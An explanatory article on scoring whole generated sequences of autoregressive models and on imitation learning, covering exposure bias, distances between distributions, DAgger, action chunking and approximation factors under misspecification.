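# Evaluating whole generated sequences of autoregressive models, and whether guarantees from training hold in deployment

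## Scoring one step and scoring the whole sequence

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time, conditioning each element on all the earlier ones. In large language models, the best-known example, the elements are tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some driving policies, robot simulators and models of medical histories work the same way, with actions or diagnoses in place of words. Engineers usually train these models on single steps and often score them on single steps too, although users receive whole sequences. Research on whole-sequence evaluation examines how to measure complete outputs and how far a good result on the training data still applies after deployment.

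A factorisation from elementary probability ties the step to the sequence. For three tokens a, b and c it reads

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b),

where the bar means "given". A sequence of H tokens has H such factors; H is the horizon, and the tokens before a given step are its prefix. The factorisation is exact, so a model with every next-step probability right also has the distribution over whole sequences right. The difficulties concern models that are slightly wrong, which in practice means all of them. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, treat the prefix as a state and the next token as an action, which turns the model into a policy, a rule for choosing actions. On that reading, theorems about robots that imitate an expert also apply to text.

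### True prefixes and generated prefixes

Suppose a model has to continue the even numbers from 2, so the right continuation is 4, 6, 8, 10. Teacher forcing means training or scoring each step with the true earlier steps as input. Scored this way, the model predicts 4 after "2", 7 after "2, 4", 8 after "2, 4, 6" and 10 after "2, 4, 6, 8". Only the 7 is wrong, and the true 6 replaces it in later inputs, so the next-token accuracy is three in four. In a rollout, the model generates the full sequence by feeding its own outputs back to itself, so the 7 stays in the input. If the model has learned to add two, it continues with 9 and 11, and only one of its four numbers is right.

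*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of models that learn the update rules of cellular automata, distinguishes three measures: step accuracy under teacher forcing, the share of sequences with every step right under teacher forcing, and step accuracy in rollouts. The counting model scores 75%, 0% and 25% on these. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) uses a more lenient test for models that reason before they answer. The test checks only the final answer, which is the last token of the rollout, and treats everything before it as auxiliary computation.

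Exposure bias is the mismatch between the true prefixes a model sees in training and the prefixes it generates itself. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how early errors can shift later prefixes, causing errors to compound.

A model can score well on each step and still get most whole sequences wrong. If each step is right with probability 0.99, errors are independent, and no error can be undone, a rollout of 100 steps is entirely right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument that language models' errors grow exponentially with length relies on this calculation. Later sections test whether errors are independent and whether they can be undone.

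The product doesn't require independence if its factors are conditional probabilities. *ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026) defines each step's error as the probability that the step is wrong given that all earlier steps of the rollout were right. Subtracting each error from 1 and multiplying the results gives the exact probability of a perfect rollout. The rollout matches the true sequence until the first error, so when there is a single correct continuation and the model always picks its most probable token (greedy decoding), teacher forcing and rollout agree on whether a sequence is perfect. Exposure bias affects what comes after the first error, when the model either recovers or strays further from the true sequence.

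Average step accuracy also leaves out how the errors are spread over the sequences. For example, if a model makes 100 errors in 100 sequences of 100 steps each, its step accuracy is 99%. That figure is the same whether all the errors fall in one sequence, leaving the other 99 perfect, or every sequence contains one error.

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of score on 640 small models of eight designs, which they trained to continue periodic strings of symbols. Average one-step accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.9%, depending on how complex the strings were. A GRU, an older recurrent design, reproduced all 100 withheld symbols in 92.5% of its runs. A transformer, the design behind most language models, did so in 61%, with about 24 times as many parameters. In a smaller comparison, the one-step and rollout scores ranked two models of roughly equal size in opposite order. A model of the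 RWKV design had a slightly lower one-step loss than the GRU (0.039 against 0.047) but reproduced only five of eight strings, while the GRU reproduced all eight. Eight runs are too few to show which design is better in general, and the strings are far simpler than language.

The choice of score can also change which training method looks better. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares teacher forcing with training on the model's own rollouts, for a model that forecasts a robot's motion. Teacher forcing did better only on one-step forecasts. Beyond that, the advantage of rollout training grew with the horizon, up to the longest forecast examined, 368 steps. The test set had only four independent trajectories, but a developer who had looked only at one-step error would have picked the wrong method for any longer forecast.

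### Three distances between distributions

Exact accuracy makes sense only when there is one right answer. But a question can have many good answers, and a patient's history can continue in many ways. In these cases, we have to compare two probability distributions over whole sequences, P from the process that produced the data and Q from the model. Three measures of the distance between P and Q recur in the literature.

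Total variation is half the sum, over all possible sequences, of the absolute difference between the probabilities P and Q assign to each sequence. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no sequence has positive probability under both.

Squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all sequences. It ranges from 0 to 2 in the convention Jiang and colleagues use, but some authors halve the sum.

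Joint KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over whole sequences drawn from the true process, where P and Q are the probabilities that the true process and the model give each sequence. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a sequence that the true process can produce. It is also asymmetric, because the average is over sequences from the true process, not the model.

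A two-token example shows how they behave. Each token is the weather on one day, either dry or rainy. In the true process, the first day is equally likely to be dry or rainy, and the second day repeats the first with probability 3/4. The model wrongly gives the first day a 3/4 chance of being dry. It gives the correct probabilities for the second day if the first was dry, but if the first was rainy, it wrongly gives dry and rainy equal probability.

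| Two days | True process P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| dry, dry | 0.3750 | 0.5625 |
| dry, rain | 0.1250 | 0.1875 |
| rain, rain | 0.3750 | 0.1250 |
| rain, dry | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |

Total variation is 0.25, squared Hellinger distance about 0.092 and joint KL about 0.209.

KL has a property that makes it convenient for sequences, an exact chain rule. The joint KL equals the sum, over all steps, of the KL between the true and the modelled next-step probabilities, averaged over true prefixes. For two tokens:

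joint KL = KL of the first token + average over the true first token of (KL of the second token given the first).

In the example, the first day contributes ½ ln(4/3), or 0.144. On the second day the model is wrong only after rain, where the KL is ¾ ln(3/2) + ¼ ln(1/2), or 0.131. Half of all true sequences begin with rain, so the second day contributes half of this, or 0.065. The sum is 0.209, which matches a direct calculation from the table. Squared Hellinger distance has no such equality. Xu and colleagues instead give two inequalities, one of which includes a factor of H.

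The prefixes in the chain rule are the true ones that teacher forcing supplies. The usual training objective, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each true next token. Xu and colleagues point out that minimising the expected sum of these losses is the same as minimising the joint KL. So a teacher-forced score can carry information about whole sequences if it is log loss summed over the steps. Next-token accuracy, by contrast, records only whether the model's top choice was right.

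Inferring a distance from a measured loss is harder. Expected log loss equals the joint KL plus the entropy of the true process (its inherent unpredictability), and nobody knows that entropy exactly for natural text. A lower held-out loss therefore shows which of two models is closer to the process in KL, but not how close either is. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) also cautions that low held-out loss does not by itself imply good output. For code, the standard check is to run the generated program against tests.

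### The largest gap a score can show

A scoring rule assigns every complete sequence a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. An auditor can seldom foresee which rule will matter to users, but total variation limits how much the expected scores under P and Q can differ for any of them. It equals the largest such difference that any scoring rule can produce. *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) states this equality in general form.

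This holds because the difference in expected score is the sum over all sequences of score × (P − Q). The sum is largest when the rule gives 1 to every sequence that P makes more likely than Q and 0 to the rest, and it then equals the total excess of P over Q. Because both distributions add up to 1, this excess equals the total shortfall elsewhere, so it is half the sum of absolute differences. In the weather example, the worst rule gives 1 to "rain, rain" and 0 to everything else. The true process then scores 0.375 on average and the model 0.125, a gap of 0.25. For scores between −1 and 1, the largest gap is twice the total variation. Xu and colleagues state their version for that range but leave out the factor of 2.

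Nobody can compute total variation directly for long texts, since the number of possible sequences is astronomical. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound through KL:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

For the weather model, the bound is 0.32 and the true value is 0.25. The bound is demanding for long sequences. To guarantee that no score differs by more than 0.1, the joint KL must be at most 0.02, which over 100 steps leaves 0.0002 per step. Once the joint KL reaches 2, the bound is 1 and no longer rules out any difference in scores. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for that range, which bounds total variation by √(1 − e^(−KL)). This bound is close to 1 in that range but always stays below it.

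The GRU that reproduced all eight strings had fully predictable targets, so their entropy was zero and all of its loss was KL. That loss was 0.047 per symbol, which gives a joint KL of 4.7 over 100 symbols. If the GRU had sampled each symbol from its own probabilities, it would have reproduced the string about 1% of the time (e^(−4.7)). It succeeded every time because Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding. A bound on Q describes sequences sampled from Q, but a different decoding rule in deployment produces a different distribution, which may be better or worse.

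### What a guarantee covers

In this literature, a guarantee is a bound, under stated assumptions, on the distance between the model and the process that produced the data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves such a bound for choosing the model with the highest likelihood from N candidates, given n independent training sequences. If the true process is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between the chosen model and the process is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n. With a million candidates, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037. Total variation is at most the square root of the squared Hellinger distance, so it is at most 0.061 here. If each sequence is scored from 0 to 1, the average scores under the model and the process therefore differ by at most 0.061, whatever the scoring rule. The formula does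 not include sequence length, but N can grow with length if every step has its own parameters.

Training on true prefixes is therefore not a handicap in itself. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a simplified kind of transformer. They found that, in the worst case, picking any model that matches every step of the training sequences takes nearly as few examples as the best possible method.

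Both results assume that the class of candidates contains a model that fits. Misspecification is the situation in which no model in the chosen class equals the process that produced the data. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, mention an expert who acts on the full history while the learner uses only the current state, and a small model that has to copy a larger one. Jiang and colleagues stress that this source of error is separate from exposure bias and can do damage even when true and generated prefixes do not differ. A guarantee then has to take a weaker form:

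distance of the learned model ≤ approximation factor × distance of the best model in the class + a term that shrinks with more data.

The approximation factor is how many times worse the learned model may be than the best one available, however much data there is. Whether it grows with the horizon depends on the training method and the choice of distance. The theorems of Xu and colleagues address this dependence.

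In all these bounds, P is the process that generated the training data. Xu and colleagues close their paper by warning that a model with a small joint KL on its training data can still be wrong when someone intervenes in a way the data do not support, when the distribution shifts, when a confounder is hidden or when the objective is misaligned. They offer no theorem or experiment for this warning, but the definitions are enough to support it. The warning applies, for example, to a model of hospital records in which each sequence lists symptoms, treatments and outcomes.

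Intervening means setting an action from outside rather than observing that someone took it. An intervention is unsupported when the data contain no case of that action after that history. If doctors never gave a certain drug to patients with kidney failure, that combination has zero weight in the chain rule, so the model can predict anything after it without changing the joint KL. The missing condition is called coverage, or support.

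Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training or test data and those that occur in use. At a second hospital with older patients, histories that were rare at the first are more common, so any errors the model makes on them count for more. In the weather example, the model's error of 0.131 after rain counted only half, but it would count in full in a place where the first day is always wet.

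A hidden confounder is an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty. An accurate model will predict more deaths after the drug, even if the drug helps. More records of the same kind cannot correct this, because the model already matches the recorded distribution.

An objective is misaligned when training or testing rewards something other than what people want from the system. For example, a model that matches medical records perfectly also reproduces the doctors' mistakes. Xu and colleagues add that sharper sequence modelling may amplify historical bias in such data. They call for checks of support and identification (whether the causal question can be answered from the data at all), robustness analysis, audits of constraints and fairness, and human oversight where the stakes are high.

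## A driving policy learned by imitation

Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van by copying a human driver. The network, ALVINN, took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input, and its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It trained for about five minutes while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, and could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. In this method, called behaviour cloning, researchers record an expert's actions and train a policy to predict them, as in ordinary supervised learning. It is the counterpart of teacher forcing, because every training input comes from the expert's own run.

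Pomerleau describes a gap in this method in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of the van recovering after it strays. A network driving by itself will stray now and then. The camera then shows a view that was not in the training data, the network steers badly, and the next view may be even less like the training data.

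Pomerleau used geometry to fill the gap. His software made 14 copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van were in slightly the wrong position. For each copy, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's line. He reported no run without these copies, so the paper does not show how much they helped. The method also depends on knowing the right correction, which is easy to calculate for a road but not for most tasks.

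### How one error becomes many

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the damage grows at most with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step off the road. Let ε be the average probability per step that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert meets.

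Until its first departure from the expert's actions, the learner is in the same situations as the expert and pays the same cost. The probability that it has departed by any given step is at most the sum of the error probabilities so far, which is at most εH. After a departure, each step can cost at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert. Adding up εH over H steps gives

expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the expert + εH².

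If ε = 0.01 and a car never gets back once it has left the road, the probability that it is off the road at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing these probabilities over a drive of 100 steps gives an expected 37 or so steps off the road. If errors did not carry over, the expected number would be 1. The bound is 100, which is uninformative because the drive has only 100 steps. The bound is more informative for small ε. At ε = 0.001, the expected number of steps off the road is 4.9 in a drive of 100 steps and 18.8 in a drive of 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the expected number.

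Accidental recovery softens this only a little. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. Its expected number of mistakes is given by the formula for a sequence in which a second error cancels the first. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the formula still gives about 29 mistakes.

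### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed collecting the missing data by letting the learner make its mistakes during training. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works as follows.

1. Record the expert performing the task, and fit a policy to the recording.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
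4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new policy to the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert may also drive for some steps so that a poor policy does not fill the data with useless situations.

The bound changes because ε now refers to the situations the learner itself meets. It also needs a second quantity, u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To derive the bound, start with the expert in control throughout. Then give the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until it drives the whole way. Each extension changes the expected cost only if the learner errs on the added step, and then by at most u. Over H steps this gives

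expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the expert + uεH.

If an expert can undo any mistake in five steps, u is 5, and the extra cost for ε = 0.01 and 100 steps is at most 5. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn ends the drive, u can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic in H again. ε may also not be small. For DAgger, ε is the error of the best single policy in the class on all the situations collected. The theorem also adds a constant to the bound and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH.

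Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so the kart can fall off. A human supplied the steering, and the learned policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Behaviour cloning didn't improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

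DAgger was also tested on handwriting recognition, a task much closer to text generation than driving is. The model read one letter at a time, with its previous guess as an additional input. Without that input, it got 82% of characters right. Training with the true previous letter (teacher forcing) raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is modest, but only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, so mistakes had little effect on later predictions.

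DAgger requires an expert who remains available and can name the right action without being in control. This is expensive or impossible for many tasks, and most practitioners still use plain recordings.

### A guarantee without the horizon

Foster and colleagues argued that a policy trained on recordings alone can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Their theorem, introduced above, applies if the expert's policy is among the candidates and training uses log loss. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the learner's and expert's average scores differ by at most about 0.06, for any method of scoring whole trajectories from 0 to 1 and any number of steps in the drive.

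A simpler version of the argument shows why the horizon drops out. Suppose the expert and all the candidates are deterministic, so that each always does the same thing in the same situation. If a candidate departs from the expert at some point on more than a share p of drives, the probability that it matches all n demonstrations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, it is 95% certain that every candidate with p above 0.0017 will fail to match at least one demonstration. This calculation does not depend on the length of a drive. Log loss extends the idea to policies that assign probabilities to actions, because its sum over a trajectory measures how probable the policy makes the expert's entire sequence. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues obtain a gap of at most 0.014 in this example, tighter than the general bound of 0.06.

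The older bound is still correct, but it uses only ε, an average that leaves out how the errors are spread over the drives. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the average loss is the 37 steps calculated above if errors fall at random, but only one step if they all fall in the 1% of drives that begin in fog. A bound based on ε alone has to allow for the worse case, whereas Foster and colleagues control the share of drives that contain any disagreement.

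The scale of the reward accounts for much of the remaining difference. Ross and Bagnell allow a loss of up to 1 at each step, so the total can grow with H, whereas a horizon-free gap requires the score of the whole trajectory to stay within a fixed range. Parameters also matter, because if each step has its own, the logarithm of the number of candidates grows in proportion to H. For a deterministic expert, the guaranteed gap grows with the horizon as follows.

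| Scoring | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 for the whole trajectory | no growth | H |
| 0 to 1 for each step | H | H² |

With separate parameters and a score for each step, H² is the best that any method can achieve from recordings alone, and DAgger improves on it if mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues prove that with shared parameters, which nearly all practical systems use, no interactive method can beat log-loss training on every class of policies, though one can do better on particular classes. In a two-step task they construct, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but a simple second action repairs any mistake in the first. DAgger learns the repair within a few episodes, while a method that works from recordings has to learn the complicated rule.

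The guarantee is weaker when the expert's choices are partly random. If each step is scored separately, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H², and interaction does not remove this in general. Human writing is closer to this case than to a deterministic expert, since people continue the same text in different ways.

Foster and colleagues found in experiments that, with the total reward on a fixed scale, the loss relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a small language task, in which a transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings. That explanation is consistent with the theorem, which takes the size of the policy class as given.

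It also doesn't apply to the kart. A linear function of a tiny image could hardly reproduce a person's steering exactly, so the true policy was almost certainly outside the class. The next section discusses this case.

### When actions are continuous

These results count an action as either right or wrong. That works for letters and buttons, but a steering angle is a real number, so a learner will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A learner can estimate such a function to within about 1/n from n exact samples, but in the worst case its probability of predicting a new value exactly is zero. Under the earlier definition, ε is then 1 at every step, and total variation and Hellinger distance are also at their maximum, however close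 the copy is. It is more useful to ask how fast small deviations grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a learned policy's errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance shrink exponentially with time. They constructed tasks that are stable both with the expert in control and with no control at all. On these tasks, any learner restricted to smooth policies that react only to the current state can end up with an error at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. For systems that are unstable without control, the factor is 2ᴴ, and no choice of policy or training method avoids it if the learner has only the expert's recordings.

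The proof for stable systems uses two possible worlds that produce identical demonstrations. With one of its parameters set to 0.4, a small deviation in a certain direction is multiplied at every step by 1.4 + a in the first world and by −0.9 + a in the second, where a is the strength of the policy's reaction to the deviation. The expert in each world cancels the deviation at once, with a = −1.4 in the first and a = 0.9 in the second. The demonstrations therefore never show a deviation in that direction, and the learner cannot tell which world it is in. The two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, where a deviation would shrink. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes them 1.15 and −1.15, and an error then grows 66-fold in 30 steps. A learner that left the system alone would be safe in both worlds, but it would fail to reproduce the demonstrated actions.

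In simulations of such a system, the validation loss of a cloned policy fell throughout training while its rollouts performed worse. Over long runs, even random actions performed better than the learned policies. The random actions were wrong from the start, but they did not respond to the resulting deviations and so did not amplify them.

These theorems describe worst cases. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its losses stayed flat as the horizon grew. But the theorems show that even for a smooth and stable system, a small error on the expert's data does not guarantee a small error in use.

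### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

Robotics engineers had already adopted two practices that help with imitation learning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains when and why they help.

In action chunking, the policy observes the current state, chooses a short series of actions and carries them out without observing the state again. In a stable system, deviations shrink by themselves as long as the policy doesn't react to them wrongly, and carrying out a whole chunk gives them time to shrink. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the chunks are long enough and the policy is stable in its own model of the system, the squared error of the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data. This constant does not depend on the horizon, and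 the necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

The robot has to execute the chunk of actions as well as predict it. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. A low-level controller kept the robot arm stable in that task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, naive chunking performed very badly.

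Unstable systems require different training data. Zhang and colleagues add random disturbances to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The disturbances push the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. If half the demonstrations are disturbed and half are clean, and both the system and the policies are smooth, the bound on the trajectory error grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. The clean half is needed because disturbances also shift the average path, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs can retain an error that more data will not remove. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance on HalfCheetah.

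When the labels were the intended actions, the method did about as well there as DAgger, even though the engineers collected all the data in one round and never ran the learner during training. Zhang and colleagues did not determine how much repeated interaction could add, and they caution that random disturbances may be unsuitable for robots doing delicate work.

Disturbances of this kind, like Pomerleau's shifted images, supply situations close to the expert's path. They would not have prevented another failure that Pomerleau reported. He trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction. On the way back it swerved from side to side, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. Shifting the training images by 1.25 metres would not have produced any with a ditch on that side.

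## Training on likelihood when no available model is right

When no model in the class is right, as with the kart's linear policy, training selects an imperfect one that depends on how the training objective weights different mistakes. With log loss, the learned model can be hundreds of times further from the true process than another model in the same class, even with unlimited data.

### One parameter for two kinds of prompt

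Jiang and colleagues show this with a small example. A model receives one of two contexts, such as prompts, and writes H tokens, each 0 or 1. The common context occurs with probability 1 − 1/H, and after it the true process flips a fair coin for every token. The rare context occurs with probability 1/H, and after it every token is 1. The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and 1, for both contexts. It writes a 1 with probability σ(θ/√H) after the common context and σ(θ) after the rare one, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so σ(0) is ½.

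No value of θ is right for both contexts. At θ = 0 the model flips a fair coin after both, which is correct only for the common context. A higher θ makes ones more likely after the rare context, but it also makes the coin slightly unfair after the common context. The table compares the two ends of the range of θ for H = 10,000.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ones after the common context (correct: 5,000) | 5,000 | 5,025 |
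| Average number of ones after the rare context (correct: 10,000) | 5,000 | 7,311 |
| Joint KL from the common context | 0 | 0.125 |
| Joint KL from the rare context | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Joint KL in total | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.062 |
| Total variation | 0.0001 | 0.197 |

At θ = 1, the model generates a 1 with probability 0.5025 at each token after the common context. The number of ones in 10,000 fair flips has a standard deviation of 50, so the model's average of 5,025 is half a standard deviation too high. Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 to every sequence with more than 5,012 ones. After this context, about 40% of true sequences and about 60% of the model's would score 1.

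Average log loss is lower at θ = 1 because the loss adds up over tokens. A single rare sequence has a loss of 6,931 at θ = 0 and 3,133 at θ = 1. Such sequences make up one in 10,000, so the higher θ reduces the average loss by 0.38, more than the 0.125 it adds after the common context. This reduction doesn't help anyone who needs the whole sequence to be right, because a model that writes a 1 with probability 0.73 will practically never write 10,000 of them in a row. Both settings fail on one prompt in 10,000, and θ = 1 also makes the output worse on the other 9,999. The upper limit on θ hardly matters, since without it the likelihood would peak at about θ = 1.04.

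Jiang and colleagues point out that a context of probability ρ adds at most 2ρ to the squared Hellinger distance but can add an amount of order ρH to the log loss. In the example, the learned model's squared Hellinger distance is about 300 times that of the best model. For sequences ten times as long, the ratio is about 3,000.

Giving the model true prefixes does not help here. The tokens are independent given the context, so the model makes the same predictions after its own prefixes as after true ones, and exposure bias cannot arise. More data can make the result worse. A training set of 1,000 sequences has a 90% chance of containing no rare sequence, and the fitted θ is then close to 0. A set of 100,000 contains about ten rare sequences, which push θ close to 1. The optimiser does not cause the failure either, because the log loss is convex in θ and has no false minimum.

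The same thing can happen without a shared parameter. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case with two candidate models. With sequences of 100 tokens, for example, model A could be perfect except on one prompt in 2,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Model B is perfect on that prompt, but on half of all prompts it gets the first token wrong a fifth of the time. A fails on 0.05% of sequences and B on 10%, but A's average loss per sequence is 0.5 and B's is 0.11, so training on likelihood selects B. If A gave one of those correct tokens a probability of zero, a single training sequence with that prompt would make its loss infinite.

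### Why adding up the steps costs a factor of H

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for log loss and squared Hellinger distance, the approximation factor is at most of order H × ln W. This factor is how many times worse the learned model may be than the best model in the class. Here, a token's true probability is at most W times the probability the model gives it. Their two-model case shows that no better bound in terms of H and W is possible.

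With limited data, a training set may also happen to contain too many rare sequences. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce this risk by training models on several separate parts of the data and comparing them on the rest. They also address large W for the case where a small model learns from a large one whose probabilities are available. They mix a little of the large model's probability into the small model's before taking the logarithm, so no correct token can produce an enormous loss. This replaces W with a mild logarithmic term, but the factor of H remains.

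Changing the loss function would not remove it in general, as long as the objective is a sum over steps. The proof uses a guessing game. The prompt is a random string of H bits, and the true process writes the same secret string of H bits whatever the prompt. The model has separate parameters for each step, and setting them means choosing a complete string as a guess at the secret. Step h writes bit h of its guess if the earlier output agrees with the guess and the prompt differs from it. Otherwise it writes an error symbol.

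If every step uses the secret as its guess, the model fails on only one of the 2ᴴ possible prompts. But when each step has its own parameters, minimising a sum over steps means minimising each term separately. The term for step h involves only the first h bits, so the guess chosen at that step cannot take later bits into account. Half the time the next bit contradicts the current guess, and the next step needs a new one. The finished model therefore contains about H/2 different guesses, each of which makes it fail on one prompt. It fails about H/2 times as often as the best model, even though the learner knew the true process exactly up to each step.

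The failure in this game is too rare to matter in practice. With 100 tokens, the best model fails on one prompt in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, and a model that fails 50 times as often would still seem perfect. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger construction as an open question. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee better than order H for such objectives. The damage is much greater in the coin example, but that example covers only log loss.

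### Comparing models on whole sequences

The training data do contain enough information to avoid the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics that compares models in pairs on whole sequences. For models A and B, let r be the probability B gives a training sequence divided by the probability A gives it. The sequence then counts

(√r − 1) / (√r + 1)

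in favour of B. This number is always between −1 and 1, whereas the log-likelihood comparison uses ln r, which has no limit. Averaging it over the data gives B's advantage over A. The method selects the model whose strongest rival has the smallest advantage over it.

In the coin example, let A be θ = 0 and B be θ = 1. Each rare sequence counts almost 1 in favour of θ = 1, but only one sequence in 10,000 is rare, so the rare sequences contribute about 0.0001 in total. The common sequences contribute about 0.03 in favour of θ = 0, so the comparison favours θ = 0 by a wide margin.

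This method's approximation factor is a constant that does not depend on sequence length. The proof gives a factor of 68, which is probably far from tight. If the true process is in the model class, the guarantee matches that of log loss up to a constant.

The method requires a lot of computation. A million candidates form about half a trillion pairs. For a model with continuous parameters, the method has to search for the best model and its strongest rival at the same time, which is much harder than minimising a loss.

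Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can remove this obstacle in general, if a common assumption in cryptography is true. They study autoregressive linear models, which compute next-token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, much like a language model with every layer frozen except the last. Minimising log loss for these models is fast. But no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant approximation factor, or even one that grows only as a power of ln H. This holds even for algorithms that may return a model from outside the class.

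The assumption concerns learning parity with noise. In this problem, someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. Cryptographers assume that no fast algorithm can distinguish these labels from random ones. The proof spreads the faint signal in each label over all H tokens of a sequence, so each token on its own looks almost like a fair coin flip.

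More computing can reduce this factor. For binary tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues divide the sequence into blocks of K tokens and learn each block as a unit, with a constant factor per block. These factors add up over H/K blocks, so the total is of order H/K. For 1,000 tokens and K = 10, this is 100 instead of 1,000. For any fixed K, the running time is polynomial in H, but the data and computing needed rise very steeply with K.

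### The square root of the horizon

Fast algorithms could achieve factors of order H, but the cryptographic argument excludes only very slowly growing factors, which left a wide gap. Jiang and colleagues closed it for learners that must return a model from the class. For binary autoregressive linear models with bounded parameters, the best factor a fast algorithm can guarantee, regardless of the number of parameters, is of order √H. Ignoring constants, the factor for a sequence of 10,000 tokens is 100 instead of 10,000.

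Their algorithm reduces the influence of exceptional sequences during training. Ordinary likelihood training updates the parameters using the average gradient of the loss. In the coin example at θ = 1, one rare sequence has a gradient about 11,000 times as large as that of a common one. The algorithm gives each sequence a weight between 0 and 1 and limits how large the weighted gradients may be on average in any direction. Within that limit, it maximizes the average logarithm of the weights, after a small adjustment. Because of the logarithm, discounting a few sequences heavily lowers this average only a little, while discounting many typical ones lowers it a lot.

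Reweighting also weakens the force that draws the parameters towards a good fit. To restore it, the algorithm adds back a small multiple τ of the ordinary gradient, which also brings back some of the pull of the exceptional sequences. Let α be the total amount by which the true probabilities exceed twice those of the best model. Up to constants, the remaining error is

α/τ + τHα.

For H = 10,000, this comes to about 10,000α at τ = 1 and 1,010α at τ = 0.001. It is lowest at τ = 1/√H = 0.01, where it is 200α. The factor of √H applies only to α, the part of the true distribution that the best model badly underestimates. If the true probability of a sequence is never more than twice the model's, the factor is a constant.

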